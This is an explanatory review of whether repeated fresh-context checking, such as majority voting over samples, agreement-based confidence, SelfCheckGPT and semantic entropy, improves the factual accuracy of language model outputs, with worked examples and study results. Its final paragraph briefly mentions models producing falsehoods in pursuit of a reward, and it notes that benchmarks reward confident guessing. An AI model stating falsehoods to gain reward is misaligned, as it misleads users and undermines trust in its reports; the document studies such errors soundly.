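# Does repeated fresh-context verification improve the factual accuracy of language model outputs?

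## What a repeated check is and when repetition can help

Repeated fresh-context verification checks the factual statements in text that a language model has written. Someone gives a model a statement or a whole finished text in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, and asks whether it is true. They may do this several times and combine the verdicts. The method needs no expert and often no reference work, and developers have built many variants of it, including votes over repeated answers, lists of separate questions about a draft, reviews by a second session, debates between copies of a model, and panels of different models. Most of these variants rely on agreement as evidence of truth, but whether five matching verdicts are more reliable than one depends on why they match.

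### How a model comes to state falsehoods

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Suppose the model is stating the year a small museum opened, and it gives 1931 a probability of 0.5, 1934 a probability of 0.3, and other years the remaining 0.2. About half of its answers will then say 1931. Each answer drawn this way is called a sample. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated answers are nearly identical.

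A model's context is all the text it can see when it produces an answer, including the earlier conversation and its own replies. A fresh context is a new session that contains the claim or text to be checked but not the conversation that produced it. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false. The verifier is the model or session that judges the claim, and it may be the same model that wrote the claim.

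This procedure has no step that checks the text against the facts. The probabilities come from training, so when the training text states a fact thousands of times, the most likely continuation is usually true. Models have more trouble with rare facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models about real but obscure items, such as artworks shown in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about invented artworks and papers. The models declined to answer more often about the invented items and did worse on the obscure ones. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Training may strengthen this habit. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence in the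 later stages of training.

How often models get facts wrong depends heavily on what people ask them. Fan and colleagues designed the HalluHard test to be difficult. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions, and every question comes with an instruction to cite sources. On this test, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model of the time, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking were 53.8% and 38.2%.

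Those percentages depend partly on how errors are counted. For law, research and medicine, a judging program extracts single claims, looks up the cited documents and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it, even if the claim is true. For programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains one invented package or function. The judging program matched human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two human annotators matched each other on 92.5%. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got down to an error rate of around 1% even without web search.

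Newer models do better on short recall questions, though the numbers measure something else. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a ranking that includes models from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Wrong answers lower that score and refusals do not, so the two figures imply that roughly 12% of its answers are wrong. The lowest "hallucination rate" in the ranking is 4%, for a version of Google's Gemini 4. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals, rather than the share of claims that are false. A model can easily get a low rate by declining most questions, and a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest at 8%.

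### What a new check can change

Asking the same model the same question in the same context changes only the random sampling. Voting over many samples can remove occasional errors, but it reduces accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model asked when a museum opened answers 1934 three times in ten and 1931 otherwise. A vote over many samples will almost always choose 1931. If the museum opened in 1934, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 30% to almost zero. Resampling also can't fix self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers the model gives on every sample.

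A fresh context removes the influence of earlier turns, so the model cannot copy mistakes it made in them. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns on the tasks that required citations, and that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. They attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In programming, rates fell in later turns, probably because the requests became narrower. A new session can still make the same mistake independently, since the incorrect references in the first answer arose with no earlier answer to copy.

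Removing context can also make a claim harder to check, because a verifier needs enough of the surrounding text to know what the claim means. HalluHard describes this problem with checking programming answers piece by piece. Some function calls looked invented only because they were defined elsewhere in the same conversation or answer. A web search for the isolated call would return nothing, so the judge was given the entire response instead.

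A different model was trained differently and perhaps has different gaps in its knowledge. How much the gaps differ has to be measured, since models learn from overlapping text and tend to be wrong about the same things more often than chance would predict.

New evidence, such as a web page or a database entry, can also help by supplying a fact that repeated asking would never bring out. The HalluHard results on research questions suggest that web search helps considerably, but that models find the right paper much more easily than they report its contents correctly. Web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the unsupported share fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

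Longer reasoning within one answer does not replace any of these. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most, but it was higher at medium effort than at low.

People also repeat checks for different purposes, and a method that works for one can fail for another. One purpose is to choose the best of several answers, which works only if at least one of them is good. Another is to flag false claims in a text and let a reader decide what to do about them. A third is to rewrite the text, which takes more than knowing that the year 1931 is wrong, because the new version must give the right year or leave out the sentence. A model may be better or worse at judging answers than at producing them, and this difference is called the generation-verification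 gap. If a model judges no better than it writes, using it to check an answer offers little more than generating a second answer would.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Take a draft with ten claims, seven true and three false, and a verifier that keeps eight of them, six true and two false.

- Precision is the share of the kept claims that are true: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of the true claims that the verifier keeps: 6 of 7, or 86%.
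- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.80 here and is low whenever either of them is low.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half.

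As an example of AUROC, suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six pairs of one true and one false claim, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

Precision, recall and F1 depend on whether the target is true claims or false ones. If the same verifier is treated as a detector of false claims, it flags two claims, one of which is false. Its verdicts are unchanged, but its precision is now 50%, its recall 33% and its F1 0.40. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target the researchers used. Fan and colleagues note that precision alone is also easy to inflate, because a model can make fewer and less informative claims. To limit this effect, they sampled a fixed number of claims from each response.

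### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical case for repeating a check goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. In the theorem, an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is greater than 1/2, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is less than 1/2, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely, so a single voter is best.

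Adding two voters to a group can change the majority only when it rests on a single vote. In that case, the other votes cancel out, leaving one deciding voter, who is right with probability p. If the new voters are each independently right with probability p, they correct a wrong result when the deciding voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right result with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability minus the second is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. For example, three voters who are each right with probability 0.6 reach the right majority with probability 0.648.

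That argument depends on p² being the chance that both newcomers are right, which assumes that their votes are independent. Once we fix whether the claim is true or false, learning that one voter erred must not change the chance that the next one errs. If the second newcomer always votes like the first, the second vote adds no information. A fresh context removes one source of dependence by stopping verifiers from reading each other's verdicts. But two sessions of the same model still share everything the model learned in training, including whatever it learned wrongly. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same items more often than they would if they were independent.

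Voting improves accuracy on both true and false claims only if the verifier's probability of being right exceeds 1/2 for each kind. High overall accuracy does not guarantee this.

### One hundred claims

Suppose a text contains 100 claims, of which 80 are true. A verifier accepts a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.4 (a false acceptance). On average, one check keeps 76 true claims and 8 false ones, so 76 of the remaining 84 claims, or 90.5%, are true, compared with 80% before the check.

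If we run three independent checks and keep the claims that at least two accept, a true claim survives with probability 0.993 and a false one with probability 0.352. On average, that leaves 79.4 true claims and 7.0 false ones, so 91.9% of the remaining claims are true. The gain over a single check is small, but precision keeps rising with more checks and approaches 100%.

If the verifier instead always accepts the same 8 of the 20 false claims and always rejects the other 12, its average error rate is unchanged, and a single check would not reveal the difference. Repetition still recovers the few true claims that the first check rejected by accident, but it does not remove the 8 false ones. However many checks one runs, the share of accepted claims that are true cannot exceed 80 out of 88, or 90.9%.

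The last column of the table shows a third verifier, with independent verdicts but a probability of 0.6 of accepting a false claim.

| Checks, by majority | True claims kept | False kept at 0.4, independent | False kept, same 8 every time | False kept at 0.6, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 8.0 (90.5% true) | 8 (90.5% true) | 12.0 (86.4% true) |
| 3 | 79.4 | 7.0 (91.9% true) | 8 (90.8% true) | 13.0 (86.0% true) |
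| 5 | 79.9 | 6.3 (92.6% true) | 8 (90.9% true) | 13.7 (85.4% true) |
| 11 | 80.0 | 4.9 (94.2% true) | 8 (90.9% true) | 15.1 (84.1% true) |
| 101 | 80.0 | 0.4 (99.5% true) | 8 (90.9% true) | 19.6 (80.3% true) |

The third verifier judges 84 of the 100 claims correctly on a single check, but the majority accepts more false claims with each extra pair of votes. In the limit, it accepts every claim, and the text is 80% accurate, the same as with no checking.

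Real verifiers will fall between these cases, with a different probability of acceptance for each claim. If the verdicts on each claim are independent draws, then as the number of checks grows, a majority vote ends up keeping every claim whose acceptance probability is above 1/2 and dropping every claim below it. Repetition therefore converges on the verifier's usual verdict about each claim, whether or not that verdict is correct. For example, if the verifier accepts 8 of the false claims with probability 0.85 and the other 12 with probability 0.1, the average is again 0.4 and no single verdict is certain, but voting still ends with 80 true and 8 false claims.

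A stricter rule than majority voting is to keep a claim only if every check accepts it. With the third verifier and three checks, this rule lets through 4.3 false claims, compared with 13.0 under majority voting, and 94.1% of the claims it keeps are true. It also rejects more than 11 of the 80 true claims. With ten checks, 99.7% of the claims kept are true, but only 48 of the true claims remain. Losing true sentences may be acceptable in a medical leaflet, but not in a summary that has to be complete.

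Requiring three unanimous checks also doesn't remove errors that the verifier makes every time. If the same 8 false claims always pass, this rule keeps 68.6 true claims and all 8 false ones, so 89.6% of the accepted claims are true, slightly less than with a single check. If the verdicts are independent and the false acceptance rate is 0.4, the same rule gives 98.2%. Acceptance by three out of three verifiers can therefore be strong evidence or hardly any, depending on whether the verifier repeats the same errors, which can't be determined from the verdicts on one claim.

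The overall level of agreement is also not a guide to whether repetition will help. Three independent checks at 0.4 all agree, for or against, on about 74 of the 100 claims. The verifier with the fixed errors agrees with itself on about 89, yet it gains almost nothing from repetition. To tell the two apart, we need a set of claims that someone has already established as true or false by other means.

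## Voting over repeated answers from one model

The simplest way to repeat a check is to ask one model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model answers from the same prompt each time, without seeing its other answers. It never judges a finished claim, so the only check is how many answers match.

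### The procedure and its first results

Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is called chain-of-thought prompting.
2. Sample many responses at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies. Wang and colleagues drew 40 responses per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

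The method returns the most common of the extracted answers a₁, …, aₘ. This is the answer a that maximizes Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where each term is 1 if response i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues compared voting with a single response built from the most likely token at each step. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The single response from PaLM-540B, a Google model, subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25.

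Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra questions in AQuA. Gains on commonsense questions were smaller, for example from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Five or ten samples usually produced most of the gain. Newer models have long since replaced these, and the results matter now mainly because they established the method's reputation.

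Wang and colleagues argue that voting works because correct reasoning leads to one answer by many routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives each of 20 wrong numbers 3% of the time. Out of 40 samples, about 16 will be right and only one or two will give any particular wrong number, so the vote is almost always correct.

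Errors in recalling facts are probably more like the earlier museum example, where one wrong year was more common than the right one and won the vote. A slip in arithmetic can happen at any step and produce almost any number, but a model asked for a date has little to work out, and every sample depends on the same associations from training.

The 2022 experiments included two tests of factual knowledge, which PaLM-540B answered without consulting documents. Voting raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. These gains are much smaller than the 18-point gain on GSM8K. The model wrote out its reasoning on both tests, so voting may have corrected errors in reasoning more than errors in recall.

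The answer that wins the vote can also be correct even when the reasoning behind it contains errors. In one example, the question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. A sampled response correctly answered no by comparing two population figures, but Wang and colleagues note that the figures were not exactly right. Anyone publishing the whole explanation would still have to check them.

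### Voting and longer reasoning on factual questions

Few studies have tested voting on short factual questions. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0, from five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used 100 questions each from BoolQ, from a commonsense test and from a set of forecasting questions, plus 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including a plain majority vote, and none consistently beat a single sample. On the forecasting questions, every method performed about as well as chance. Raising the temperature changed the most common answer for only 2.9% of question-model combinations.

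This is weaker evidence against voting than it may look. The basic prompt told the models to answer with just one word, so there was no written reasoning to vary. A four-point gain, like PaLM's on BoolQ, would be four questions out of 100, which is easy to miss. Voting helps in arithmetic because mistakes scatter across different answers. On yes-or-no questions, all the wrong votes land on the same answer, so these questions are probably not the most favorable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them that.

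Their results show that in mathematics too, mistakes sometimes converge on one wrong answer instead of scattering. They looked at problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, where the most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65–87% of all the wrong responses, depending on the model. Looking only at failed votes inflates this figure, because a vote is more likely to fail when the mistakes coincide.

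More evidence is available on longer reasoning, which uses extra computation on one answer instead of many. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without web access. One of its three tests was SimpleQA, a set of short questions, each with a single factual answer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The Gemini models improved at first with larger reasoning budgets, because the smallest budgets cut off their reasoning before it finished.

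Most of the change came from how often the models attempted an answer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA at high reasoning effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 after inventing supporting details, and the answer was wrong. By contrast, Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell with more reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

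Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that covers voting. It applies to any procedure that questions a fixed model any number of times, without letting it look anything up, and combines the responses. The final answer depends only on the question, the model and random draws, so it can't carry more information about the truth than the model already contains. Formally, I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c), where A is the correct answer, R is the final output, M is the trained model, c is the question, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

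A second inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, the probability of an error is at least 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m. For a birthday the model has learned nothing about, I is zero and m is 365, so any procedure will be wrong at least 88% of the time. A blind guess is actually wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. For a yes-or-no question, the bound falls to zero and places no limit on accuracy.

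Under this argument, voting can still help when the model contains information that a single answer fails to bring out, and that does happen. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested Mistral-7B on trivia questions and found that, for many questions the model got wrong at first, at least one later sample was correct. The share of questions with at least one correct answer leveled off at around 30 samples. But a vote discards a correct answer that appears only a few times in thirty, so recovering that answer requires another way to recognize it.

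### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

Voting can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, which the average effect can hide. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the average and per-question effects on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64.

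Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting pushes accuracy on each question toward zero or 100%, and it can raise accuracy by more than it can lower it. With four options, the right answer can lead with just over 25% of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The right answer can be outvoted only if it has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy by at most about 50 points. The largest measured gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

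The count of harmed questions therefore overstates the damage, because a question counts as harmed even if the model's accuracy on it fell only from 2% to zero. Average accuracy, which improved slightly, matters more to someone who has to choose one policy for all questions. But the improvement did not hold on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to test predictions made in advance, where Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Llama's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weaker evidence of how voting affects a competent model.

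Choosing the number of votes perfectly for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that these figures overstate the achievable gain by several points. One simple rule is to draw eight samples, accept the leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise vote over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64. It used fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

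The rule fails to improve accuracy because agreement between samples is a poor guide to which answers are right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when fewer than half agreed, though its high-agreement group had only 35 questions.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

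Wang and colleagues found that agreement among a model's sampled answers rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty. Developers now use agreement to decide when to trust an answer, when to ask a more expensive model, and when to flag a statement as doubtful. One measure they use is semantic entropy, which is based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

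*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest test of this practice. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For every set of 50 samples, Ding recorded the share that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct.

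The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was generally higher on AIME than on GPQA. A model that is guessing is unlikely to give the same number twice on AIME, while random answers on GPQA agree at least a quarter of the time.

GPT-4.1, the largest model in the family, gave the most consistent answers and benefited least. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples matched in 77% of the entries, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those entries. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all entries, so the error rate was only four points lower when agreement was that high. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting, whose majority answer was wrong in 42% of all entries but only 28% of those with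 at least 80% agreement.

Some of this agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%, though these drops are uncertain with so few questions. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Questions without listed options would not have this problem, so the GPQA figures may exaggerate how often a model agrees with itself about a wrong fact.

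The audit has other weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody logged the model versions or dates. Ding partly made up for this by repeating the comparison on 48 questions, using known model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's, 89% against 82% on average, but each model was right 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% error rate should not be applied to current models. In a small check on newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it had that level of agreement.

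GPQA is also designed to be difficult, and a few of its answer keys may be wrong. On easier questions, most high-agreement answers would be correct because most answers overall would be.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer. They also differ from older models in size and training, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in which the user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five tests eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off.

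Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide with a collision index. If a problem has n wrong samples and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The index C is the probability that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are right, four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 18. Of the six wrong samples, only the four that give 12 can form matching pairs, so C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. The index is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they are all the same. The published figures are averages over problems with at least two wrong samples.

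| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The first three tests consist of mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, has ten. If wrong answers on MMLU-Pro were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, the index would be about 0.11, but they coincide far more often than that, even with reasoning off.

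Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. The chance of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024 if reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent. However, they are not fully independent because they come from only two sets of weights, and several of the individual differences are uncertain. The index might also rise because a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, and the problems it still gets wrong may be ones that tend to produce a particular mistake. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both versions had at least two wrong samples. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.124.

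Voting should help less when wrong answers coincide more often. For a comparison on MATH-500, Althoubi added four models, for a total of eight. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to fix, and in both groups the gain was about a quarter of the errors made with one sample.

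Reasoning models have fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong, but on those that remain, voting is probably less likely to pick the right answer. The spread of wrong answers matters mainly on problems where fewer than half of the samples are right, since a correct majority always wins. In the two Qwen3 models, reasoning cut the average share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across all eight models, the vote picked the right answer on 9.8% of these problems with reasoning and 14.4% without, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

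Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains why agreement failed to identify the right answers in Bahuguna's experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models were not reasoning models. Agreement also still gives some signal when a model reasons. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. On the other four tests together, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869.

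Multiple-choice tests also limit how well agreement can predict correctness, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions. If it guessed on every question it couldn't answer, a bit more than half of its correct answers were lucky, and nothing in its output would distinguish those from its wrong guesses. Althoubi calculates that even a signal that perfectly separated guesses from other answers would then have an AUROC of only 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor but closer to that limit than to a perfect score of 1.

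### Giving more weight to confident answers

In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each response by its probability, adjusted for length, so that confident responses would count more. PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% with the weights and 74.4% without them, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all of its responses.

Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote on eight models and five tests, for a total of 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the response and the number of hedging words. None of the combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

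The main reason is that weighting rarely changes the result. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. A signal's meaning can also change with the model's settings. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but of error with reasoning on. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote, so those might do better.

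Bahuguna's measurements show in more detail why an answer's probability is a poor weight. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave its chosen letter a probability more than 700 million times that of the next option. Its reasoning has apparently settled the answer by the time it writes the letter. This margin was slightly larger for correct samples than for wrong ones across different questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison a vote depends on.

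### How much wrong agreement voting produces by itself

Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer without influencing one another if the model has a stable preference for that answer. Suppose a model chooses option B, which is wrong, 70% of the time on a particular question. Fifty independent samples will contain about 35 votes for B, and so will the next fifty.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the agreement behind wrong votes arises in this way. They used Ding's data, in which many questions have several sets of 50 samples. For each set with a wrong majority answer, they calculated from the other sets for the same question how often the model was right and how its wrong votes were split among different answers. They then simulated sets of independent votes with those probabilities, kept the sets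 that also produced a wrong answer, and compared their average agreement with that of the real sets.

On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the real agreement, depending on the model and prompt, and on AIME it reproduced 59–78%. When the simulation instead spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only about 34–55%. Most of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers therefore follows from a preference for particular wrong options and requires no further connection between the samples.

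The agreement on AIME that the simulation didn't reproduce may come from how the data were collected. Different participants wrote different prompts, so the model's preference on a question could shift from one set to the next. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, the simulation produced more agreement than the real data contained. They also ran five open models with a single fixed procedure, and the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both tests. Because both the models and the procedure changed, this doesn't show which made the difference.

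The part that Zhang and colleagues can reproduce, which they call "mechanical", is still an error, because all the samples share a preference for a wrong option. The method can't determine whether that preference came from training data, the wording of the question or somewhere else. Because the samples share it, extra ones seem mostly to measure the preference more precisely, and a moderate number seems enough to find it. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, in 60.3% of cases.

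## Flagging false claims by disagreement between samples

Repeated samples can also flag doubtful claims without choosing an answer. A detector takes text the model has already written, draws new answers from the same model, and gives the original a score that rises with disagreement. If the score passes a threshold, the software can withhold the claim, look it up or send it to a person. If a model gives seven different opening years for a museum in ten attempts, a vote is unlikely to find the right one, but the spread still shows that the year needs checking.

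### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied this idea to whole passages, with a method that needs no external database and no access to token probabilities, which companies often hide. GPT-3 wrote 238 short biographies, plus 20 more samples for each from the same prompt, and the researchers compared every sentence of the original with the 20 samples. They tried five ways of comparing them. In the most accurate one, a language model is prompted to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, with yes scored as 0 and no as 1. If 6 samples support a stated birthplace and 14 don't, the sentence gets an average score of 0.7.

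Human annotators found errors in about 73% of GPT-3's sentences. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. The best variant reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Random scores would get 0.73, because that is the share of sentences with errors.

A detector that works well on text with this many false sentences can be much less useful on more accurate text. Suppose it flags 80% of false sentences and 20% of true ones. About 92% of its flags are correct when 73% of the sentences are false, but only 17% are correct when 5% are false.

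### Semantic entropy

Samples can differ in wording and still agree about the facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgment.
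3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups.

The simplest estimate of p is the share of samples in the group, which requires nothing but the text of the answers. Suppose six of ten samples say in various ways that the museum opened in 1931, three say 1934 and one says 1928. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

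The value ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten different phrasings of "1931" would also score 2.30.

If the museum actually opened in 1934, a disagreement score of 0.90 might be high enough to trigger a check. But if all ten samples said 1931, the score would be 0 and the error would go undetected.

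The grouping can also go wrong. The researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.698. They also tested 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely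 to be true.

All of these models are now obsolete, but there is newer evidence that sampling helps. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared a five-sample check with signals that need less computation, such as the model's stated confidence, on an Apple on-device language model. On trivia questions, the five-sample check scored 0.194 higher in AUROC than the best of those signals.

Farquhar and colleagues' method is meant to detect errors they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method isn't meant for common misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

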